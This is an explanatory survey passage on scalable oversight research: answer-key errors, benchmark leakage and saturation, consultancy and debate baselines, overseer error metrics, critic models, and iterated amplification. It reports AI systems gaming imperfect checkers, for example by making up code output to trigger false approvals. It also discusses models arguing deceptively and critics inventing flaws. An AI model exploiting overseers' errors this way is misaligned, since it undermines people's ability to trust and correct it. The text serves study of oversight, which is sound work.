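Some of these gains may come from how the questions were chosen for checking. Zhai and colleagues used the models' attempts to find questions where models and the key disagreed, and a search of that kind will find more errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them. Human experts made the final decisions, so the corrections are probably mostly sound. Anyone who cleans an exam this way should also check a random sample of questions on which the models and the key agree.

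Even a careful correction can be disputed. One computer science question was about speeding up a language model by having a quick draft model propose words that a larger model accepts or rejects. Test-takers had to work out how often proposals are accepted when the two are the same model. The original answer was "less than always," because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences, but it was corrected to "always," as the theory implies. An engineer could defend the original answer, and a capable model could probably convince a layperson of either one.

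### What a wrong key does to the results

Take a two-option exam on which 10% of the keys are wrong, meaning that the option marked wrong is really the right one. If an overseer's true accuracy is *A*, her measured score is

M = 0.9 × A + 0.1 × (1 − A)

because she gets credit on the faulty questions only when she is mistaken. A true accuracy of 95% shows up as 86%, and 85% shows up as 78%. Both scores are too low, and the ten-point difference between them has shrunk to eight. No overseer who always finds the truth can score above 90%.

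If the two options come from a longer list, the right answer to a faulty question may not be among them. Suppose the key is wrong, one of the other three options is right, and the experimenter draws one of those three at random. Two times out of three, the overseer has two wrong answers to choose from. If she picks each half the time, the measured scores become about 89% and 80%. The loss is smaller, but her answers to those questions are only noise.

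The damage is worst where an oversight experiment is most interested in the result, on questions the model appears to get wrong. Some of those answers are real mistakes, and others are right answers that the key marks as wrong. For the simple case with 10% wrong keys, the shares are:

| Model's true accuracy | Measured score | Share of "wrong" answers that are actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 25% |
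| 85% | 78% | 39% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |

If a model is right 95% of the time and the answer key is wrong on more than 5% of questions, most of the model's marked mistakes would be correct answers. An experimenter who counts how often overseers correct these mistakes would mostly be counting how often they reject correct answers, and a method that helped overseers recognise correct answers would score worse. Stronger models therefore need answer keys with fewer errors, but it is also harder to find people who can correct those keys.

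A larger exam reduces sampling error but not the error caused by wrong answers in the key. On 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. With the 128 questions that Kenton and colleagues used per task, it extends nearly 9 points. A thousand questions with faulty keys would give a precise but inaccurate estimate, so it is often better to spend money on checking 200 questions than on collecting more.

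### When the questions leak

A public exam gradually spreads across the web as people copy its questions into other datasets, discuss the hard ones and publish their answers. Developers then collect this text for training. GPQA's makers tried to slow this down with a password-protected download, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmarks. The password stops automatic collection of that file, but not of copies posted elsewhere.

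Leaked exam answers can affect either side of an oversight experiment. A policy that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is, and it may not be able to explain them, which makes honest arguments look weak. A judge model that has memorised them does more harm, because it is supposed to stand in for someone who doesn't know the answers. It can pick the right answer whatever the other models tell it, and its accuracy is then wrongly credited to the oversight method. Human overseers who are allowed to search the web create a similar problem, because they can now find some of the questions and their answers online.

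Shuffling the options prevents a model from relying on a memorised letter, but not from recognising the answer itself. Unpublished questions are safer. HLE's organisers keep a private set for this purpose, and an experimenter with a modest budget could commission a hundred new questions and compare a model's scores on them and on the public exam. A much lower score on the new questions would suggest a leak, although they might also just be harder.

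### When the model passes the experts

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because models had saturated it, meaning the best ones scored too high for the exam to separate them. It also gave more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private. Vals AI no longer runs the exam on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. Its last ranking, from 1 September, has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra.

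That score leaves about 7 wrong answers out of 198, too few to show whether an overseer's corrections are more than luck. Some of the seven may also be errors in the answer key. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of Diamond's questions, or 16, may be invalid. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra must agree with the key on at least nine faulty questions. Some of those may have an answer that a good guesser can identify despite the fault. The model may also have learned to predict question writers' mistakes, or seen the answers in training.

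Models at this level also score well above the specialists who checked the questions, so GPQA can no longer be used for sandwiching in its original sense. This makes the exam more realistic in one respect, because the overseer now faces a model that is better than everyone at the task. The experimenter still has the answers to check the results against.

Saturation does much less harm to experiments in which the researchers assign the answer a model defends. In consultancy, the model argues for the wrong answer half the time regardless of what it knows, and in debate one of the two models always does. Non-experts are no better at GPQA than before, so the gap in ability between them and the models has widened. Saturation does remove the supply of honest mistakes, which experimenters need to study open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it believes, or to test whether a critic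 can find the flaws in another model's work. A model told to defend a false answer knows the answer is false, and its arguments may have different weaknesses from those of a model that is sincerely wrong.

### Keeping a gap between model and overseer

Researchers can keep using a saturated exam by choosing a weaker overseer. Kenton and colleagues used judges from Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. This is cheap and lets researchers see how the result changes with the gap in ability between judge and debater, but it doesn't make the stronger model err more often. A very weak judge may also fail because it can't follow an argument, which is weak evidence of how a thoughtful person would do who follows the argument but doesn't know the subject. For GPQA, new human non-experts would be the better choice where money allows.

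Researchers could also keep only the questions that the strong model gets wrong. This provides honest mistakes again, but it also raises the share of questions with faulty answer keys, as the table above shows, so it makes sense only with verified answers. HLE-Gold, with 668 questions, is large enough for this. A model that is right on 70% of them leaves about 200 mistakes, and one that is right on 90% leaves about 67. Since models answer somewhat differently each time, the experimenter should pick the questions in one run and collect the answers for the overseer in another. Some errors will not recur in the second run, and those that do are the stable ones. The overseer must also see some questions that the model got right, or she can score 100% by always rejecting its answer.

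Using an older model is a simpler way to return to the middle position. A model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond still makes about 50 mistakes, and if its weights are public, other researchers can repeat the experiment years later. But the finding may apply only to old models. When Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment on misleading arguments with a newer model, they got a different result, even with the shortened stories. Older models are good for developing a method and comparing its variants, but researchers then have to test the best variant on a current model.

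Writing harder questions is the most direct remedy, and the most expensive. Reasoning tests used to rely on text-only tasks that take experts a few hours, that experts do better than models, and that are easy to grade. Epoch AI argues that this recipe is obsolete, and that a hard test now has to give up at least one of these features. Some of these choices don't work for oversight. Visual puzzles like the furniture test often favour ordinary people, and tasks without a clear right answer, such as the professional assignments that *Xpertbench* (2026) scores with detailed checklists, lack a simple answer key.

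Dropping the requirement that experts do better than models suits research on oversight well. Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. The program replaces the answer key, so no human expert has to be ahead of the model. The experimenter must keep the program from the overseer, who could otherwise just run it. Until a model solves a problem, there is also no known right answer to pair with a wrong one, so debates between two fixed options are impossible. The results may not apply to other kinds of problems, since a solution that a program can check is unusually easy to verify.

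HLE-Gold, with new measurements of how non-experts do on it, is probably the best current choice for most experiments on short questions. GPQA Diamond is still good for assigned debates and consultancies, and for comparison with earlier work. Scores on GPQA rose quickly, so HLE-Gold won't stay hard enough indefinitely either.

### Reading a model's ability from questions it has solved

A saturated exam may still show which of two models is more capable. Someone designing an oversight experiment needs to know which one is, for instance when the policy and the judge both score above 90%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether the way a model solves easy questions predicts how well it does on hard ones.

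The researchers simulated saturation using past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and treated a question as saturated if the three best models of one half-year all got it right. They then took 16 newer models, from late 2025 and early 2026, and looked only at the saturated questions that each had answered correctly. Because all of these answers are right, any difference between the models has to come from the transcript, the record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use. The task was to predict each model's ability on the remaining, harder questions, which came from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity exams, including GPQA Diamond and HLE-Gold.

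The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which showed more ability. Its average squared error was 0.26, about 5.3 times smaller than a baseline's. Scoring transcripts one by one gave an error of 1.01, and measuring simple features such as length gave 0.86. Neither was reliably better than the baseline.

The baseline was easy to beat, though. It gave each new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, so it did not account for newer models tending to be better. A forecast that continued the trend would have been a stronger comparison. The weak baseline affects the factor of 5.3 but not the finding that transcripts carry some information.

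Much of the information was in the models' reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the error rose from 0.27 to 0.94 on science questions and several-fold in coding and cybersecurity. This limits the method's use, because many companies don't show the full reasoning of their best models.

The method also failed on some earlier models. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could test it on releases back to early 2024, comparing transcripts did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. This was itself an oversight problem, because the judges were assessing an unfamiliar kind of work by models more capable than the ones they had learned from.

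## Choosing what the overseer must beat, and scoring it

An overseer's score means little on its own, so experimenters compare it with baselines, which are simpler arrangements run on the same questions. Getting 75% of two-option questions right with a stronger model's help is good if the overseer would have scored 55% alone, but poor if the model was right 90% of the time.

| Baseline | What happens | What beating it shows |
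|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The overseer answers without help | The stronger model's output was useful to her |
| Simple deference | She copies the stronger model's answer | She corrects more answers than she spoils |
| Consultancy | One model argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time | The method tells her more than one advocate who is as likely to be wrong as right |
| Open consultancy | One model argues for the answer it chose | The method improves on letting a model explain its own answer |
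| Full source text | She reads a text that normally only the stronger model sees | Arguments about the text help her more than the text does |

Direct answering is the lowest bar. A variant shows the overseer the model's answer but no argument for it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, treat this as the closest match to an ordinary AI judge that assigns rewards. If the overseer's score rises only when she also sees the arguments, she must have learned something from them that she could not get from the answer alone.

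Deferring to the model, which means accepting its answer without checking it, is hard to beat when the model is capable and honest. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time, so an overseer who always deferred to it would have outscored most oversight methods.

### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

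Kenton and colleagues ran each question through consultancy twice, once with the consultant assigned the right answer and once with the wrong one. They wanted to imitate the worst case of human feedback, which doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They warn that this is a weak baseline, because half the time the overseer hears only the case for a wrong answer.

Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of arguments for right answers and 60% of arguments for wrong ones. With assigned sides, her accuracy is

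0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65

Now let the consultant choose, and suppose it chooses correctly 84% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on Kenton and colleagues' text-only tasks without a hidden article. Her accuracy becomes

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.82

She is no better at spotting a bad argument than before, and she would have scored 84% by copying the consultant. A new method that brought her to 75% would beat assigned consultancy by ten points and lose to the other two baselines. (Real overseers may do worse than this in open consultancy, since the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than average.)

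### Letting the consultant choose its side

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that researchers studying debate should check that it beats open consultancy. Roger had a demanding case in mind, in which a non-expert questions a model that knows more than she does and may be trying to mislead her. The training has three steps:

1. The model picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification.
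3. The non-expert reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Her estimate is the model's reward.

After training, the model picks the final answer to a new question and the non-expert no longer judges anything, whereas in assigned consultancy her verdict is the final answer.

The argument depends on the truth being easier to argue for. Suppose the best case for the right answer would make the non-expert 80% confident in it, and the best case for the wrong answer would make her 60% confident in that one. A model trained to maximize reward will argue for the right answer, even if it would otherwise mislead her. In assigned consultancy, she hears only one of the two cases. Either would leave her more than 50% confident, so she accepts whichever answer she hears argued and is right half the time. To do better, she would have to know that arguments for right answers usually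 leave her more than 60% confident.

If the false case is at least as persuasive as the true one, a deceptive model can make open consultancy fail every time, while random assignment still gives the right answer half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question could toss a coin instead.

Open consultancy might beat debate if the non-expert's reactions are noisy. When chance affects her more than the quality of an argument does, the outcome of a single debate is nearly random. A consultant that can't predict the noise still gets the most reward on average by always taking the side that is slightly more persuasive on average. Roger gave open consultancy a 70% chance of beating both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY, and a 50% chance on GPQA for a version that reasons before choosing a side.

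Akbir Khan, a debate researcher, replied that there is no reason to expect the truth to be more persuasive when the overseer hears only one side. A layperson could read a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or one that it is irrational, and accept whichever she saw. In a debate, she would have to compare the two. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better for very capable models, but thought it was unclear for which tasks this starts to matter.

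Another commenter, whose team had used assigned sides, said they did so to make methods comparable. If a model is right 90% of the time, an overseer who always defers to it scores 90%, which leaves little room for one method to look better than another. This is a good reason to assign sides when measuring how much an overseer learns from a transcript, but open consultancy is the better comparison for judging whether a method is worth using.

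Published experiments called "open consultancy" usually leave out the training. Kenton and colleagues reused the consultancies they already had in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues also used a model without this training, and note that Roger considers the training important for a strong baseline. Without it, the experiment can't show what a model would argue after learning what persuades its overseer.

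### Measuring whether truth pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a score for the condition in Roger's argument. They run each question twice. In one run a model argues for the right answer, and the overseer ends up giving that answer the probability *p*(true). In the other a model argues for the wrong answer, and she gives that one the probability *p*(false). The agent score difference is

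ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

With the 80% and 60% from above, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to one, because the overseer heard different arguments in the two runs. A positive score means a model earns more by arguing for the truth. An overseer who believes everything scores 0 no matter how accurate the model is, so this measure doesn't reward deference.

The logarithm becomes infinite if a probability is zero, so in practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use squared errors instead. In their formula the squares cancel, which leaves

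ASD = 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false))

with a maximum of 2. They tried it on 100 school maths problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge scored 1.24 without any arguments and 1.23 after reading one side's argument. Debates scored about 1.4, and consultancies in which the judge could ask questions scored below 0.4. They suspect that the questioning made the judge easier to manipulate.

The method needs models that lie convincingly when told to, and those may behave differently from a model that has learned to lie. An average can also hide bad cases. If lying is rewarded more than honesty on one question in five, a model that recognises those questions will lie on them, even if the average score is well above zero. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also examining the worst cases, since a single piece of insecure code could do great damage. Reporting the share of questions with a negative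 score would help too.

### What makes the overseer weaker

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with an information gap, the model could quote from an article that the overseer didn't have, and a tool confirmed that the quoted words appeared in it. This setup is a reasonable proxy for supervising a model that has read a huge code base or thousands of pages of records. The gap is also easy to control, because the experimenter can give the overseer the whole text and see how much better she does.

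An information gap, where the model has an article that the overseer can't see, is a poor stand-in for supervising a model that understands more than its overseer. The overseer could follow the article if she had it, and one well-chosen quotation may be enough to answer the question. The gap also makes direct answering too easy to beat, because an overseer without the article is mostly guessing and almost any relevant quotation will raise her score.

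An ability gap, where the judge and the model see the same material, is closer to the long-term problem, but its size varies a lot between experiments that all describe a weak judge and a strong model. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the stronger model solved 73.7% of the coding problems and the judge solved 65.2%. In another, the stronger model solved 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles and the judge solved 12.5%. Giving the judge more text would not close an ability gap, so only experts or the answer key can show how well an overseer could have done.

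Even a large ability gap between two models may differ from the gap between a person and a far more capable AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that their judge and policy have similar designs and training data. A person might misunderstand a model in ways that a smaller, similar model would not.

### Counting both kinds of error

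Suppose the overseer approves or rejects each answer, and the experimenter then compares her verdicts with the answer key. Write TP for the number of right answers she approved, TN for wrong answers she rejected, FP for wrong answers she approved (false approvals) and FN for right answers she rejected (false rejections). Then

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

false approval rate = FP / (FP + TN)

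false rejection rate = FN / (FN + TP)

Accuracy can look good simply because most answers are right. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 instead, since accuracy rewards an overseer who gives the same verdict by default. It averages one score for right answers and one for wrong answers, and gives the two equal weight however many there are of each:

macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

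The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth, from −1 for always wrong through 0 for no relation to 1 for always right:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here are four overseers who each judge the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right:

| Overseer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
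|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Lenient | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 74% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Careful | 60 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 81% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Strict | 49 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.37 |

For the lenient overseer, the correlation is (68 × 6 − 24 × 2) / √(92 × 70 × 30 × 8) = 360 / 1,243, or 0.29. For the overseer who approves everything, the formula gives 0 / 0, which by convention counts as 0.

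The lenient overseer beats approving everything by four points but still approves 80% of the wrong answers. The strict overseer is no more accurate than someone who approves everything, so she is no better for choosing final answers. But her verdicts are far more informative about which answers are right, which makes them much more useful for training a model.

### Scoring confidence and progress

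Overseers often give a probability instead of a verdict. To check their calibration, an experimenter sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If group *g* contains *n* of the *N* answers, then

calibration error = sum over groups of (*n* / *N*) × |share right − average confidence|

For Bowman and colleagues' MMLU votes, the overconfident group (84 of 100 votes, 99% confident and 81% right) adds 0.84 × 0.18, or about 0.15, to the calibration error. Good calibration isn't enough, though, because an overseer who says "70%" about every answer in the example above has a calibration error of zero but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

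When an experiment trains a model on an overseer's verdicts, researchers often report the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (training on true answers − weak baseline)

If the weak baseline reaches 72%, the method 74% and training on true answers 77%, the method's two-point gain recovers 40% of the gap. If training on true answers reached 92%, the same gain would recover 10%. The measure is also unstable when the gap is small. In the first example, a one-point error in the method's score changes the result by 20 percentage points, so a paper should also report the three accuracies.

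### Why false approvals do more harm in training

The extra reward a policy earns for being right is *t* − *f*, the share of right answers the overseer approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that if the overseer errs at random, the policy improves when this difference is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. In this simple model, raising the false approval rate by ten percentage points does as much damage as raising the false rejection rate by ten.

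Real overseers make errors that depend on how an answer is written, so a policy can learn to repeat whatever triggers false approvals and avoid whatever triggers false rejections. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, the policy stopped using that format and took longer to reach nearly the same accuracy as usual.

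When the checker instead approved any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Approving any answer containing "Certainly" reduced accuracy less, to about 64.3% where it levelled off, because the policy could put the word before a real calculation. The overall error rate at the start did not predict which outcome would occur.

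Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same pattern across 58 studies. The harm depended less on how often a checker erred than on whether the policy could find and reproduce the error. They also report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments, false approvals did slightly more harm than false rejections even when errors were random. Policies scored 20.8 without errors. With *t* − *f* fixed at 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals.

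That last difference is small, and Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, could not establish that either kind of random error is generally preferable. They found that policies tolerate a lot of both. They trained a model on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on GPQA Diamond, where its best score rose from 54.0% to 60.0%. When they reversed the rewards for a random 30% of questions on each pass, its best score was 60.3%. They ran each setting only once, and the errors changed from pass to pass, so the model could not learn to rely on them.

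False rejections still slow learning, and Gupta and Joshi cite cases where they also lowered the final accuracy. They are more dangerous when a critic is being trained too, because a critic that earns reward whenever the overseer rejects an answer is also rewarded for causing false rejections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation partly because it falls when either false acceptances or false rejections increase, and they treat a fall during training as a sign of reward hacking.

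Error rates measured before training can also be far too low. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one checker's false approval rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked became stronger. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

### Reading a published result

- Which baseline did the method beat? If it was only assigned consultancy, look for the stronger model's own accuracy, since that is what deference would have scored.
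- Which gap separated the overseer from the model? For an information gap, look for her score with the full text. For an ability gap, look for both scores when each answers alone.
- Who was the overseer? A small model may fail because it can't follow an argument, and a person may fail because she trusts the model too much.
- How many questions were there? With 200 different questions per condition and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about ten points. Using the same questions in both conditions usually reduces it, but several transcripts of one question don't count as several questions.
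- Did the experimenters record what the overseer believed beforehand? If not, a reader can't tell a right answer that the method produced from one she already had.

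## Helping the overseer with critiques and smaller questions

An overseer who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge part of it. She may not know whether a proof is valid, but if someone points to line 12 and explains what is wrong there, she has much less to check. A critic, a model that looks for flaws in another model's answer, gives her this kind of help. Decomposition breaks the question into smaller ones that are easier to answer or check. Neither method requires anyone to argue for the opposite answer.

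### Training a model to find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques by imitating people (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People wrote summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and pointed out flaws in summaries written by models. The team fine-tuned language models on these examples, collected comments on the new models' output, and trained again. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The models also learned to assess whether a summary had any flaws and whether a critique was valid and helpful.

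The team then asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some saw up to eight critiques from the best model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. This group found about 50% more flaws than people without help, in roughly the same time.

A longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better, because people may have accepted false critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a planted flaw that was hard to spot. Other people found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The summary writers judged 73% of the unassisted critiques and 71% of the assisted ones valid. Valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help, so the extra flaws were mostly real.

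This was an easy task by the standards of scalable oversight. It took people ten minutes at most, and they could check every critique against the text. The critic mainly pointed out things they could have noticed themselves, which is different from helping someone who doesn't know the subject.

### Producing, recognising and explaining errors

A model may be able to tell that an answer is wrong without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing three ways of getting an answer from the same model:

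- **Producing:** take a single answer.
- **Recognising:** take two answers and keep the one that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Explaining:** take two answers, have the model criticise both, and keep the one whose critique people judge less serious. An invalid critique doesn't count against an answer.

Suppose a model gives two independent answers to a question, each with a 60% chance of being right. A perfect choice between them would be right 1 − 0.4², or 84%, of the time. If choosing by the model's own judgement is right 75% of the time and choosing by its critiques is right only 70% of the time, the five-point gap reflects the ability to recognise errors that the critiques don't convey to the person reading them.

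In the real experiment, models were better at recognising poor answers than at explaining what was wrong with them on the summaries and on a logic puzzle. The reverse was true for addition and reading-comprehension questions. On the summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew, because their critiques and their ability to recognise poor answers improved by similar amounts.

Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that even large models may have knowledge they cannot or do not express in critiques. But the gap doesn't prove that a model has detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. The model may have detected the writing style of someone who often made mistakes, without identifying what was wrong with that particular summary.

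### Critics for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also from OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic with RLHF. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as a code reviewer would. They were supposed to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. They then ranked several critiques of the program, and these rankings served as the human feedback.

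The planted bugs made the critiques much easier to grade because the contractors knew what a good critique should mention. When the team trained critics only on unmodified programs, raters agreed less often and the critics were much worse.

CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, writes critiques of code. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's natural mistakes, and over 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely have beaten the model, but the reviewers in the study were the contractors who provided ChatGPT's training data.

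CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, which is a serious problem for an overseer who can't tell them apart.

In mixed teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams were far more thorough than people alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, but they made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did. This is a better result than usual for people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which such teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone, though the more recent experiments showed no clear effect either way. Judging one comment at a time may suit people better than judging a whole answer.

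CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low marks to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged.

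Both OpenAI studies' measurements of what critics can do are out of date, because current models are far better at summarising and finding bugs. The experimental methods are still useful, especially planting known flaws and separately counting the flaws that critics invent.

### Critics on graduate-level science

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on solutions to 191 expert-level questions from GPQA Diamond. For each question, specialists checked a correct step-by-step solution and prepared a flawed one that argued for a wrong answer. They tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with web access. The critic saw one solution at a time, judged whether it was correct, and named the first error if it found one.

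| Critic | Flawed solutions flagged | Right error named | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged about 176 of the 191 flawed solutions but identified the right error in only about 125. It rejected the other 51 or so for different reasons, some of which may be defensible, since even a model that was given both solutions with labels agreed with the specialists about the first error only 73.8% of the time. An experiment that records only the verdicts would count all 176 as successes.

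False alarms are a bigger problem, and the problem grows as the policy improves. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 solutions and 950 of them are correct. A critic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rates would flag 46 of the 50 flawed solutions and 398 of the correct ones, so only about one flag in ten would point to a flawed solution. An overseer who trusted the flags would reject hundreds of correct solutions, but would miss the real errors by ignoring them.

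Critics did better on 95 questions about applying theorems, the part of the test closest to checking proofs. On these questions, o3-mini flagged 98.9% of the flawed solutions and 23.2% of the correct ones, and it named the right error 74.7% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones probably produce fewer false alarms, but experimenters should measure these three rates for any critic they use.

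Researchers have since tried to reduce this weakness through training. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for correcting wrong answers after criticism and penalizes them for giving up right ones. An overseer's usefulness depends on a similar balance between corrected and spoiled answers. The method made models with four and nine billion parameters more accurate on science questions after criticism.

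The critic can also be weaker than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of the problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, criticised the answers of one that solved 71.67%. After revising its answers, the stronger model solved 75%, a gain of two problems out of 60. In a separate comparison that allowed 16 attempts, the stronger model scored slightly lower with the worst critiques than with none, which suggests that the content of the critiques matters and not only the chance to revise.

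Even a very weak model may be able to judge critiques. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of questions correctly but agreed with the much stronger GPT-5.4 on 95.3% of critiques. However, if 95% of the critiques were valid, a judge that accepted all of them would agree with GPT-5.4 about as often.

If a critique is too hard to judge, another model can criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on graduates in China. Graduates working alone answered 34.4% of difficult English reading questions correctly, while the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 65.6%. Graduates who read two of the model's answers scored 67.2%. Those who also read critiques of the answers scored 64.1%, and those who read critiques of the critiques as well scored 71.9%.

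The scores are consistent with a set of 64 questions, the number used in the study's other tasks, so each has a margin of error of about 11 points. The first change in score, from working alone to reading the model's answers, is clearly real, but the later changes could be due to chance. When a smaller Qwen model went through the same stages by itself on GPQA questions that were hard for it, its accuracy rose only from 22.1% to 24.3%.

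### Iterated amplification

Critiques help with an answer that already exists. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to produce good answers to questions that no person could answer alone, and to train a model on them. They called it iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a question and breaks it into sub-questions.
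2. Copies of the current model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the process starts again.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the first three steps more simply as a human answering a question with access to a model. As a safeguard, one of its proposals also has the human and the current model work together to inspect the model as it changes during training.

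One of Christiano and colleagues' test tasks shows how this can work without an answer key. A table gives the next position for each of 64 positions, and the question is where a piece ends up after up to 64 moves. Suppose the model can look up a single move. The person asks where the piece goes first, then where it goes from there, which gives the answer for two moves. The model learns to answer two-move questions directly. In the next round, two of those questions give the answer for four moves. After six rounds the model can handle 2⁶, or 64, moves, although the person never does anything harder than ask two questions in a row.

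A person would be too slow to supply all the training data, so a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. In the experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place. On all five test tasks, a model trained this way learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Learning to imitate the splits took tens of thousands of examples, compared with tens of millions for learning the tasks directly.

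These results show that the training can be stable and efficient when every split is correct. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split real questions that well.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed using the same kind of help to evaluate work rather than to produce it. Suppose someone wants to train a model to write engineering reports that she can't assess alone. She first trains simpler assistants to check calculations and summarise test data, which she can judge herself. She then grades the reports with their help. She trains a reward model on her grades and uses it to train the report writer, which can later help her evaluate something harder. This method is called recursive reward modelling, and a critic is the simplest assistant of this kind.

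The method assumes that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that bare yes-or-no answers can be an exception, but expected evaluation to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. For exam questions, the policy should therefore submit a worked solution, and the overseer should grade it along with the final letter.

In the best-known early experiment, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model in 2021 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one was left. People could grade each step by reading a short text instead of the whole book. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a variant of recursive reward modelling. The summaries were sensible, but only a few matched the quality of those written by people.

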